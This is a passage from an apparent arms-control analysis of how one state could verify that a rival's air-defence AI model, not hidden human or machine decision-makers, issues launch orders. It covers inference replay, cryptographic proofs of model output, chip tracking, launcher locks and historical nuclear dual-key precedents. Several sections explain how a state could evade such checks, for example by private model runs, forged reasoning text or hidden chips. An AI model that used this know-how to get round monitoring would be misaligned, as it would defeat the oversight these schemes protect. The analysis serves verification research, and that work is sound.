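B can rely less on A's chips by recording what goes into and out of them. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a design for rival states. Network taps copy the traffic on the cables of A's data centre, hash it, sign the hashes and send only those to B, while A stores the traffic. B later picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to bring the matching data into a sealed room, where computers repeat the computation. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room. Each side checks the work with its own small devices, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Harack suggests a similar arrangement, with the checks done in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

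To replay the 03:12 incident, inspectors would run the sealed tracks through the sealed weights with the same seed and check whether the output is again "fire". A tap on the cable from the radars would give B a record of the input that does not depend on A's account.

The design still needs extensive access. Cankaya assumes that monitors continuously watch who enters the building and what they touch, and that inspectors occasionally check random samples of the equipment. He aims to design a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. These conditions would be easier to accept at a commercial data centre than at an air defence headquarters.

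### Why an honest rerun may not match

Replay is complicated because the same calculation can give different results. Computers round the numbers in an AI model after each step, so the order of the steps can matter. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

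The order in which an AI chip adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

They suggest measuring how far a replay differs from the record. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. B's computer would run the model on the same input with the same seed, then compare the score of its own preferred token with the score of the one A recorded. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Rounding could explain a recorded order to fire if B's computer gives "hold" and "fire" almost equal scores, but not if it scores "hold" far higher.

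With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly tell the full model from a version that stored its weights less precisely. But Karvonen and colleagues combine the scores of many tokens because a single token usually carries too little information to judge reliably, and an order to fire may be a single token. B could expect to notice if A ran a different model all year, but would have more trouble detecting interference in one close decision, where a general staff might be most tempted to step in.

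A and B could remove most of this noise by agreeing on the equipment and software in advance. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and checks only that a run stays within an acceptable distance of the claimed model. That judgment is reasonable for companies with many customers and mixed chips, but too pessimistic for a command centre that runs one model on agreed machines. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software already gives identical results when the model, the program and the device stay the same.

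*ReplayAudit* reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms in 15,000 checks of honest records, which suggests that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.02%. The experiment covered training, but running a model involves the same rounding problem.

Even with exact replay, B has to decide whether a mismatch comes from a malfunction or from cheating. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off a violation as such a malfunction. If B treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

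### Replacing the rerun with a proof

A cryptographic proof would spare B the replay. The statement to prove is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *W* is the set of weights that A committed to, *x* is the input, *r* is the seed, *F* is the procedure for running the model and *y* is the order. With a zero-knowledge proof, B could confirm this without seeing the weights or the radar tracks.

Such proofs are practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Running a model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that table *R* is the product of tables *P* and *Q*, each with 5,000 rows and columns. Recomputing *R* the ordinary way would take 125 billion multiplications, but B can check it with 75 million by choosing a random column of numbers *v* and comparing *P*(*Qv*) with *Rv*. If *R* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost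 certainly differ. In the number system Sable uses, which has about 2 billion values, a wrong table would pass at most one time in 2 billion. Full proof systems extend this principle so that B doesn't have to handle the tables at all.

Making the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds for each token from a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype that can prove the output of Meta's Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip, whereas the one previous attempt to prove this model's output took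 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Making a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. One token could be enough for an order to fire, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning would be part of the given text. The proof would show that the model produces the order when given the reasoning, but not that the model wrote the reasoning, so it would still be valid if an officer had written the case for firing.

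Karvonen and colleagues identify a similar weakness in methods that check fingerprints of a model's internal state. A provider could write any text, run the model over it to get the fingerprints, and pass with a perfect score. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. Solberg reports that it proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, and puts the cost of each proof at 6.4 cents. Proofs for 10,000 decisions of that length would cost A about $640, so cost would not prevent a command centre that makes a few thousand decisions a year from using them.

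Time and secrecy are harder problems. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single token after a 1,024-token input. An interceptor may have to launch sooner than that, in which case the proof can only show afterwards what the model ordered. Sable's proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that they would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve is better suited to A because its proofs hide the weights.

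Both systems avoid rounding disputes by replacing the ordinary model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, but this version doesn't always match the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model ranks the same next token first as the original in 86.3% of cases. FlashProve's differed from the original in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. B's experts would therefore have to test the whole-number version from the start, and A would have to put that version in command.

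*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is an attempt to prove the outputs of models that use ordinary arithmetic, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Other methods take less computation but have different drawbacks. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model, but it depends on a one-time setup that both rivals would have to trust. *Maverick* adds no work for the computer that runs the model, because the checker takes part in the calculation as it happens, but B would then need a device working inside A's command centre during a crisis.

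None of these methods is ready for use in a treaty. Anthropic's team had a computer check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that there is no guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The research organisation FAR.AI's summary of its *AViD Workshop 2026* states that proving which version of a model is running appears tractable with current methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview from 1 December, states that the technical tools for verifying an agreement aren't ready to deploy. Both statements can be true, because a method that works in a laboratory may still fail against a state that controls the building being inspected.

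### Computing that A has not declared

Attestation, replay and proofs all test work that A has put on record. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes plans to confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models and notes that these plans also need ways to account for undeclared computing.

Baker and colleagues base their framework on the division between declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the state did the work it described and that the work obeyed the rules. For undeclared computing, they check that the known chips did nothing else and that the state has no hidden ones. With a perfect log for 03:12, inspectors could complete only the first of these four checks.

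The framework offers six layers of verification. Each could in principle do all four tasks alone, so inspectors who used several would have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What it would do | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Chips come from makers the verifier distrusts, and many flaws are impossible to repair after manufacture |
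| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | Showing from these data that the chips did only the declared work |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Predicting the signals of honest work, and catching data made to fool a partial replay |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
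| Interviews | Inspectors look for conflicting accounts | Staff may be able to lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Results are uncertain, and outsiders can't easily confirm them |

The decision at 03:12 might occupy a few chips for seconds, which is far below the scale these layers are meant for. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might still work at a small scale because both give access to the data itself. Sensors probably would not, because a small job could fall within their margin of error. The three layers that depend on people are also weak here, because a small operation needs few accomplices.

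*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026), published in November, reports an experiment in which a monitor learned to recognise permitted work from the electric current drawn by an AI chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between permitted work and forbidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, or about 1,000 a year per chip at that rate. It could also fail without warning if the operator had secretly run forbidden training while the monitor was learning.

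B's task would be harder than Kimpson's. In the experiment, running a model counted as permitted work and training one did not. B would need to distinguish between two running models, whose currents might look much more alike.

### Checking a sample of decisions

B may not be able to replay every decision, if only because A will resist opening so many sealed inputs. Suppose A's log holds 10,000 decisions from one year and B checks 500 of them at random. Each decision then has a 5% chance of selection. If a hidden decision-maker made *k* of them, the chance that B checks at least one of these is about

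1 − 0.95^*k*.

For 100 such decisions, this is about 99%. For 3, it is about 14%.

| Decisions B checks | Chance of checking at least one of 100 | Chance of checking at least one of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 27% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 6,300 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If all 500 checks are clean, B can be 95% confident that A made fewer than about 60 of the decisions without the verified model. This helps if B suspects that A routinely ignores its model, but not much if A would ignore it only three times, in the crises that decide whether there is a war. The checks would have a 14% chance of detecting that, far below the 50% needed to deter A in the earlier example.

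Cankaya argues that random checks favour the verifier, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must never be caught. This argument is strong if the state cheats daily but weak if it cheats only three times a year, because random checks could easily miss all three cases.

Even these figures overstate the chance of detection, because they give the chance that B looks at a decision made elsewhere, not that B notices anything wrong. If the general staff overruled the model after it answered, the logged run is genuine and will pass. If only one in ten of the decisions made elsewhere leaves a mismatch in the log, the chance of detection falls from 99% to 39% when 100 decisions were made elsewhere, and from 14% to 1.5% when 3 were.

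B can do better than purely random checks by requiring a replay or a proof for every launch and every change of alert level, and using random checks only for routine decisions. If A accepted the cost and the disclosure, B could even check all 10,000 decisions, but it would still learn only whether the model produced the recorded answers.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if B can prove that the committed weights, applied to the sealed input with the agreed seed, produced the order to fire at 03:12, the input may have been false. A's radars could sign their readings as they make them, but B would then have to trust the radars and everyone able to feed them a false target. If the target was one of B's aircraft, B can ask A to open the sealed input for that minute and compare the track with B's own flight records. B can't check the intelligence reports that might lead A to raise its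 alert level in this way.

The order may also have had no effect, because the launch crew might have been acting on a telephone call the general staff had made a minute earlier. To rule this out, B would need a check at the launcher.

The proof also doesn't rule out that someone had already made the decision. A owns the weights, so its staff could run a private copy of the model before putting a question to the official one. If the private copy agreed with them, they could ask the official model and get a perfect entry in the log. If it disagreed, they could wait or ask something else. This would let them control which questions the model officially answered without overruling it.

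B's share of the seed would make the model's answer harder to predict in close cases, but would make little difference when the model gives the same answer almost every time. To rule out private runs, B would have to account for every computer in A that could hold a copy of the model. Even then, an officer who had watched the model for a year might be able to guess its answer without a computer.

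## Can weapons be made to obey only the verified model?

A could fit its launchers with locks that open only for orders carrying the verified model's signature. The crews then could not fire on a telephone order from the general staff, even if they wanted to. This is an example of binding, a technical or institutional link that makes forces act only on the verified model's decisions. If binding worked, B would have less need to find everyone in A who might give an order, because none of them could get a weapon fired without the model's signature.

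In a technical version, the verified model would run on a secure chip that holds a secret signing key and signs only that model's output. Each order would name a launcher, a target and a time, and carry a serial number so that nobody could reuse the order. A lock in the launcher's firing circuit would check the signature and, if it was valid, open for that one shot. B's inspectors would have to confirm that the chip signs only the model's orders and that the launcher cannot fire while the lock is shut.

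Binding reduces the chance of a launch against the model's orders to zero, but a lock cannot make crews obey an order to fire. If they carried out half of those orders, Dahl's measure of the model's power would be 0.5. B could accept that, since it mainly fears an attack that the model would have rejected. Binding is less useful if B also expects A to do something, such as lower its alert level, because no lock can make a general staff send its bombers home. Binding also does not protect the model from false inputs.

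### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent, because governments have long tried to stop the people holding these weapons from using them without permission. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that blocks a weapon's arming circuits. To unlock an early version, two people connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and dialled in a four-digit code that neither of them knew in full.

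The United States developed these locks while it was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy halted further deliveries until there were plans to install PALs. American officials wanted to prevent both the seizure of a weapon by an ally and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". With a PAL, a soldier could guard a bomb or load it onto an aircraft without being able to set off a nuclear explosion.

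But a PAL checks only whether the code is correct. It cannot show whether a president thought the decision through or just approved an adviser's recommendation, and it opens for anyone who has the code. Similarly, if A's general staff had a copy of the model's signing key, they could sign their own orders and every launcher would accept them. The chip would therefore have to generate the key itself and never release it, and B would have to confirm this before the chip went into service.

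OpEdNews (2020) quotes an American official, Pender, who objected that such a lock could "not preclude seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon", although it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one. A thief would have to defeat an unfamiliar lock before the owner caught up, but A would have a much easier task because it designed the launcher, owns the workshop and can take as long as it likes.

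American officials also had to decide whether to lock all the weapons in NATO or only those with non-American forces. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on PALs for America's own Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. One postponed decision is weak evidence of reluctance, but a state has an obvious reason to be keener to lock weapons held by other forces than those held by its own.

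### Two keys for the Thor missile

Britain hosted American-built Thor missiles from 1958 to 1963 under an arrangement that gave each country a veto. Kirtland Air Force Base counts 60 missiles in 20 Royal Air Force squadrons. British crews manned the missiles and American personnel looked after the warheads. According to a debate in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, a British key activated the missile and an American key activated the warhead. The two orders came through separate national chains of command. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American detachment at the first operational squadron was responsible for receiving and acting on US warhead release orders.

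Peter Blaker, Britain's armed forces minister, told Parliament in 1983 that "dual key" arrangements did not necessarily involve physical locks. In all of them, one country owned and operated the missile, aircraft or gun while the other owned and controlled the warhead. Possession gave each government a veto, because people answering to each had to act before the weapon would work. Where Britain held the missile and the United States held the warhead, London could keep the missile on its pad and Washington could keep the warhead unarmed.

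A could use the same principle by giving one key to the verified model and the other to an officer. But A's keys would not be in independent hands, as Thor's were, because the general staff commands the officer, the engineers who maintain the model's chip and the guards at the launcher. To make the keys independent, A would have to let B's soldiers control part of each weapon. Britain accepted that arrangement with an ally, but B is the state A's weapons are meant to deter.

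### A promise in place of a key

In 1983, Britain was preparing to receive 160 American cruise missiles without a second key. William Rodgers, a former defence minister, wanted a system in which nobody could launch a missile or arm a warhead unless the president and the prime minister had both explicitly decided to do so. British and American personnel would each receive their own leader's decision and carry it out in the firing system. Another member of Parliament, David Penhaligon, asked for a physical "No" that the prime minister could use.

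The government relied instead on a 1952 communiqué, under which the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". Rodgers asked whether using the bases included launching and arming the missiles. Blaker would not go into detail, and said that no government had done so since 1952. He said Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought and manned the missiles itself, which would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds and required well over 1,000 extra service personnel.

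Ministers gave different reasons in private. *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), the secret minutes of a UK Cabinet meeting on 8 March, records the view that a dual key would deter the Soviet Union less than a single key. Asking for a dual key would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States, and might harm cooperation on Britain's Trident missiles. Ministers thought it hardly conceivable that a president would ignore the promise of joint decision. If he expected Britain to refuse, he could use many other weapons under sole American control.

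They also discussed sending the prime minister's consent to the base through separate British channels, so that an order to fire would not be valid until the consent arrived. This would have given Britain a veto only if the missile's electronics had needed the British message. A requirement in the crew's rules alone would have been another promise, because an American crew could have broken the rules and fired.

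The Americans resisted requiring a joint decision before the missiles left their bases, because NATO's commander might have to scatter them quickly to protect them from attack. In the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), the minutes of a meeting on 28 March, the defence secretary proposed a way for Britain to learn of any move made without a joint decision, so that it need not rely on its close ally's word. The RAF officer travelling with the missiles would be told to report any such move to his own commander at once, and Britain would not tell the Americans about this instruction.

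By December, the missiles were arriving. Thatcher (1983), then prime minister, assured a member of Parliament that there was "no possibility" of anyone firing them from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. She cited President Reagan's description of the arrangements as "tantamount to a veto".

A physical veto, unlike a political assurance, stops the weapon from working if one side gives the order alone. Thor had this protection. With the cruise missiles, Britain would have depended on the president's restraint and perhaps on obstruction by the RAF personnel who helped guard them. The American promise may have been sincere, but nobody ever tested it. Britain had decades of alliance as a reason to believe the promise, and B would have no such history with A. If A states that its crews have orders to obey only the verified model, B has an assurance, but B has something closer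 to a veto if the launcher will not fire without the model's signature.

### Licences that several parties sign

Harack and colleagues discuss a digital measure similar to the second key. Specialised hardware could run at full computing power only after receiving a licence, which is a signed permission to run a particular model in a particular way. A's control computers might then run only the verified model, though the political implications would depend on who issued the licences.

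| Who issues licences | What B gains | What A risks |
|---|---|---|
| A, while B sees every licence | Notice if A licenses another model | Little, since A can leave the agreement and keep using its hardware |
| B | A's hardware may stop working if A leaves | B may be able to switch off A's hardware |
| Several parties together | No party can license another model alone | Others may withhold their signatures, or an attacker may destroy their keys |

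If every party has to sign each licence, each has a veto. Harack and colleagues point out that with five essential keys in five places, destroying any one of them would stop all future licences. Requiring only some of the signatures would make the system sturdier. Suppose A and B hold two keys each, a neutral state holds the fifth, and any three are enough. The system could then survive the loss of two keys. But the neutral state would settle every dispute between A and B, and could join A in licensing a model that B had rejected.

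Multi-party licences would be most useful against a second AI, because they limit what A's chips can run. They would not stop a human channel unless the launcher also depended on the licensed chip, since a launcher with an ordinary firing button can fire without a licence. Harack and colleagues also caution that reliable chip licensing systems were not yet available when they wrote in 2025.

### Tying a device to one model

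Even a licensed chip is a general machine that could run something else under another licence. In an appendix, Harack and colleagues sketch a device that could only ever run one model. It uses a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. If anyone alters the object even slightly, the key is lost.

In one proposed design, a protective enclosure around the chip supplies a key, which the device uses to encrypt the model as it loads. A switch then blows fuses inside the enclosure so that nobody can install another model. From then on, the device uses the key to encrypt the model's inputs and decrypt its outputs, and a thief could not read the model from memory without the key. An inspector who had watched the installation would have good reason to believe that the same model was still inside.

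They call the idea speculative. Its weak point is the enclosure, which heat or vibration in the field might deform enough to destroy the key and disable the device. A's fixed batteries would expose it to less heat and vibration than a drone would, but A's air defence would still depend on a part that might fail without an attack. A second idea is to keep the model permanently scrambled in memory and calculate there, without moving a readable copy. That would protect the model from theft, but Harack and colleagues think running an AI this way may be impossible or very impractical.

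A sealed device would also prevent A from updating its model. If B introduced a new aircraft that the model could not recognise, A would have to replace every device or defend itself with an outdated model. And the device would ensure only that the chip runs the verified model, while B also needs the weapon to obey only that chip.

### Why the Oxford report expects so little

These difficulties help explain why Harack and colleagues, in a report led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expected that rules for AI-enabled weapons could be verified only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort. They first give reasons that apply to any rule about how states use AI. Models run in many places and for many purposes, and the same output can be legitimate in one setting and forbidden in another. Checking that output requires sensitive information. Even a little use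 can do great harm, so inspectors would have to check most of it. The last of these general reasons, that techniques for verifying a model's runs were very slow, is somewhat weaker now that faster proofs exist.

The transparency-security tradeoff is harsher for weapons, since nearly any detail of a design could help an enemy devise a countermeasure. To show that an AI cannot fire a weapon, a state would have to reveal enough of the hardware to show how the weapon fires, perhaps for every weapon of that type. Better ways of inspecting hardware without exposing its design might reduce this problem, but these are also speculative.

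A state can also change a weapon after the inspectors leave, which the report calls the software update problem. The least speculative remedy in the report is to load the approved model in a facility that both sides have checked, have the device encrypt it with its own key, and record a digital fingerprint of the result. Inspectors could later compare that fingerprint with one from a device in service, or even from battlefield wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues knew of no existing hardware or facility that could do this, and thought creating them might take several years, if it was possible at all.

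They found that rules about how a weapon is used are even harder to verify. A chip could enforce simple rules by shutting down after a violation, but armed forces might not accept a weapon that can disable itself. Logs could show afterwards what the weapon did, but someone would have to judge each use in context, and human judges would learn about the state's operations and equipment. Delaying the review by several years would reduce that risk to the state, but it would also reassure rivals less.

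A's launchers are a somewhat easier case than the mobile weapons the report mainly considers. They stay in known places, with steady power and room for bulky equipment, and they follow a simple rule not to launch without a signature. But B's experts would still need access to the firing circuits.

### Records of who gave the order

If A will not accept a lock, B might settle for launch records that A cannot alter. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such records to show that a human had ordered an attack. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contained no hidden autonomous mode, so they proposed collecting evidence about each use of force instead.

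Under the proposal, physical keys might store identity codes for the operator and the commander, and the weapon would not work without the keys. The state would keep a record of what the operator saw and did, possibly including video of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box" at the console, named for its open hardware and software, would store the time and a hash of that record. A second box on the weapon would log the shot and receive the hash from the console. Inspectors would collect the hashes on periodic visits. After a suspicious attack, the state could produce the full record, and inspectors could detect any change by checking it against the hash. The command would also have to come before the shot.

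Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Their records could show that the right keys were in the console and that someone pressed the button, but not whose decision that person was carrying out. A and B would use the scheme in reverse, to show that the verified model, not a person, gave the order. That is easier in one respect, because a secure chip can sign a model's output more reliably than a camera can record an officer's judgment. But the console in the 2013 design sends its hash just after the engagement, so the boxes document a launch without preventing it. If the launcher had to receive the hash before it could fire, the record would help bind the launcher to the verified model.

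Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, would make cheating too risky to be worth an uncertain military benefit. This is persuasive for a state that expects to face an inquiry afterwards, but less so for one that expects a surprise attack to win the war.

Later work adds ways to check the equipment itself. In 2021 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed that inspectors examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, which it calls verification zones. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace what each one controls. For A's launchers, the zone would be the path from the lock to the firing mechanism. B's inspectors would check that nothing could enter that path without passing the lock, and would not need to see the radars. After the inspection,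 hashes of the software could reveal changes, and a monitor could measure the radiation the hardware gives off as it runs the code. CSET wanted more research on whether these methods would work in practice, and Harack and colleagues describe the radiation method as very speculative.

Harack and colleagues also consider how to keep the 2013 records without revealing how many weapons a state has. If weapons sent hashes whenever they operated, a rival could count the weapons. The state could instead send the hashes in daily or weekly bundles that hide the number. A weapon on a mission of several months might run out of storage for the full records. If the state stored those records centrally, inspectors would have to ask whether they were genuine.

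### Forces and crews outside the scheme

British ministers saw in 1983 that a veto over one group of missiles would leave an American president with many others. A could bind its air defence batteries to the verified model and keep its bombers, submarines and long-range missiles under the general staff. Partial binding can still help. In the harsher example of the bargain, betrayal left B worse off by 11 than if it had kept control of its own forces, so B had to be 85% sure A would not betray it. If the bound weapons accounted for nine-tenths of that harm, binding them would reduce it to 1.1, and B would need to be only about 35% sure.

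But harm may not fall in proportion to the number of weapons outside the scheme. Ten nuclear missiles outside it could do most of the damage that a hundred would. B should therefore ask first for locks on the weapons that could decide a war in a surprise attack. Many of these are large and few in number, so B can more easily count them and notice any that A has left out.

Soldiers with simple weapons will keep following human orders. A lock can interrupt a missile launcher's only firing circuit, but nobody will fit one to every rifle and field gun. Binding could therefore stop a general from launching missiles against the model's decision but still leave a border unit able to start the fight that leads to the next crisis.

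### Owners who remove their own locks

A owns the launchers, so it could remove the locks it has agreed to install. B's best response is to inspect the launchers, because a missing lock, unlike a telephone call, can still be found later. Suppose A has 100 bound launchers and has removed the locks from 3. If B inspects 10 at random each month, it has a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three in any month and about a 98% chance over a year. These figures assume that A does not restore the locks and that inspectors can recognise a missing or altered one.

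The figures are much less reassuring if A waits until just before a war to remove the lock. The lock's value then depends on how long removal takes. If A needs three weeks to convert enough launchers for an attack and B inspects every week, B has a fair chance of some warning, but B may get none if the conversion takes only an afternoon.

A may also have an honest reason to want a way to bypass the lock. If launchers accept orders only from the verified model, B could disable them all by destroying the computers that run it. A could keep copies of the model and its signing chip at several protected sites, which would keep the launchers tied to the model but give B more chips to inspect. Or A could let the general staff take over when the model stops responding, but that would let humans command the launchers directly in the middle of an attack. NATO's commander had a more limited emergency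 power in 1983. He could move the cruise missiles without political approval, but he needed it to fire them.

### The fear of a foreign off-switch

States may refuse even a useful lock if a potential enemy supplies it. Pakistan's response to American help included a fear that foreign devices might let the United States disable its weapons, according to Jeffrey Ding's 2024 research on sharing nuclear safety and security technology. Pakistan developed its own controls, which the blog post *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons* (2017) describes as less sophisticated than American PALs but reliable enough to prevent unauthorised arming or launch.

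Jaffery (2026) recommends that nuclear states conduct failsafe reviews, in which each examines its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. These reviews require no foreign equipment and can make a state safer from its own officers, but they give a rival nothing to inspect. A's government might become confident that no rogue general could launch a missile, while B still worried that A's government itself would order a launch against the model's advice.

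A and B could try to agree on an open design for the lock. A would build the locks, and B would check a random sample. Each lock would need only the model's signature to open, with no regular licence or message from B, so B could not disable the weapons by withholding one. A would still have to make sure that B's experts had not slipped a weakness into the design, and B would have to make sure that A's factory had not added a second way to open the lock.

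## How could inspectors find a hidden decision-maker?

No set of locks covers all of A's forces, so B still has to look for a decision-maker that A has not declared. B's inspectors might find one, but they can't prove that none exists. A can run the verified model's channel in front of them, but that doesn't rule out another channel.

Daley (2026) accepts this limit in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements. He wants monitoring that would expose serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

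B can learn from a search that finds nothing, but how much depends on the search's chance of finding a hidden decision-maker if there is one. Suppose B is 70% sure that A is honest and needs to be about 85% sure, as in the harsher example of the bargain. If that chance is only 10%, a clean result raises B's confidence to just 72%. To reach 85%, B needs a search with about a 58% chance.

### Undeclared computers

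The best-developed methods are for finding hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, a standard unit among researchers based on an Nvidia chip.

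| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably detect only the largest of these sites. The evidence for this is a single analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for smaller sites, because a site drawing 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of mid-sized businesses. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise thought that energy monitoring might catch only large violations.

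These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be hard to hide.

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, the catalogue covered about 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This figure is not a detection rate for hidden sites, because the catalogue consists mostly of American data centres and Epoch AI gives priority to large ones whose owners have often announced them. An intelligence agency should do better. But according to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling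 fans outside, so the main visual clue can fail even at large sites.

Better chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, computing that takes 10 MW today will take about 1 MW in five years, well within the range where the software missed every site.

Purchase records may be more useful than pictures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

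Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that such records could locate 98.5% of chips. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has described how the United States and China might bring all AI chips under joint control. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, against American export rules, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to miss. Both estimates could be right, because a joint search with China's cooperation could find many chips that American customs officers lost, but together they suggest that locating 98.5% would require the search to go well.

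Even that result would not help B much. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so it fits on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The missing chips could fill nearly 38,000 such servers. A needs only one, because the hidden AI is already trained and only has to make decisions.

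In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of about eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. B therefore has almost no chance of finding a second AI by looking for its computer. If a general staff makes the real decisions, there is no such computer to find.

### People who know where orders come from

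Launch crews would be better witnesses than A's AI engineers, because they may know whose orders they follow. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to inspectors, so that they can report any that are false. A's crews could read the statement that they obey only the verified model. A crew member who had once taken a launch order by telephone would know this was false, even without understanding AI or knowing who gave the order.

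The crew member also needs a safe way to report it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings with inspectors, because a determined state could block other contact. Scher proposes rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money will probably persuade fewer people in A's launch crews than in a bank, since an officer who reveals how the country would fight a war may be charged with treason.

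A secret is more likely to be reported when more people know it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. If a hidden project needed that many people, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 94%. With a dozen officers, it would be about 11% within a year and 45% within five years. The figures for the officers may be too high, because A would choose them for their loyalty.

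A's leader could make a report more likely by publicly ordering crews to refuse and report any launch order that does not come from the model. Scher recalls a similar order from 1973, when the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. A public order would not prove that A is honest, but a general who later telephoned a crew to order a launch would be asking it to break a rule that everyone in the room had heard.

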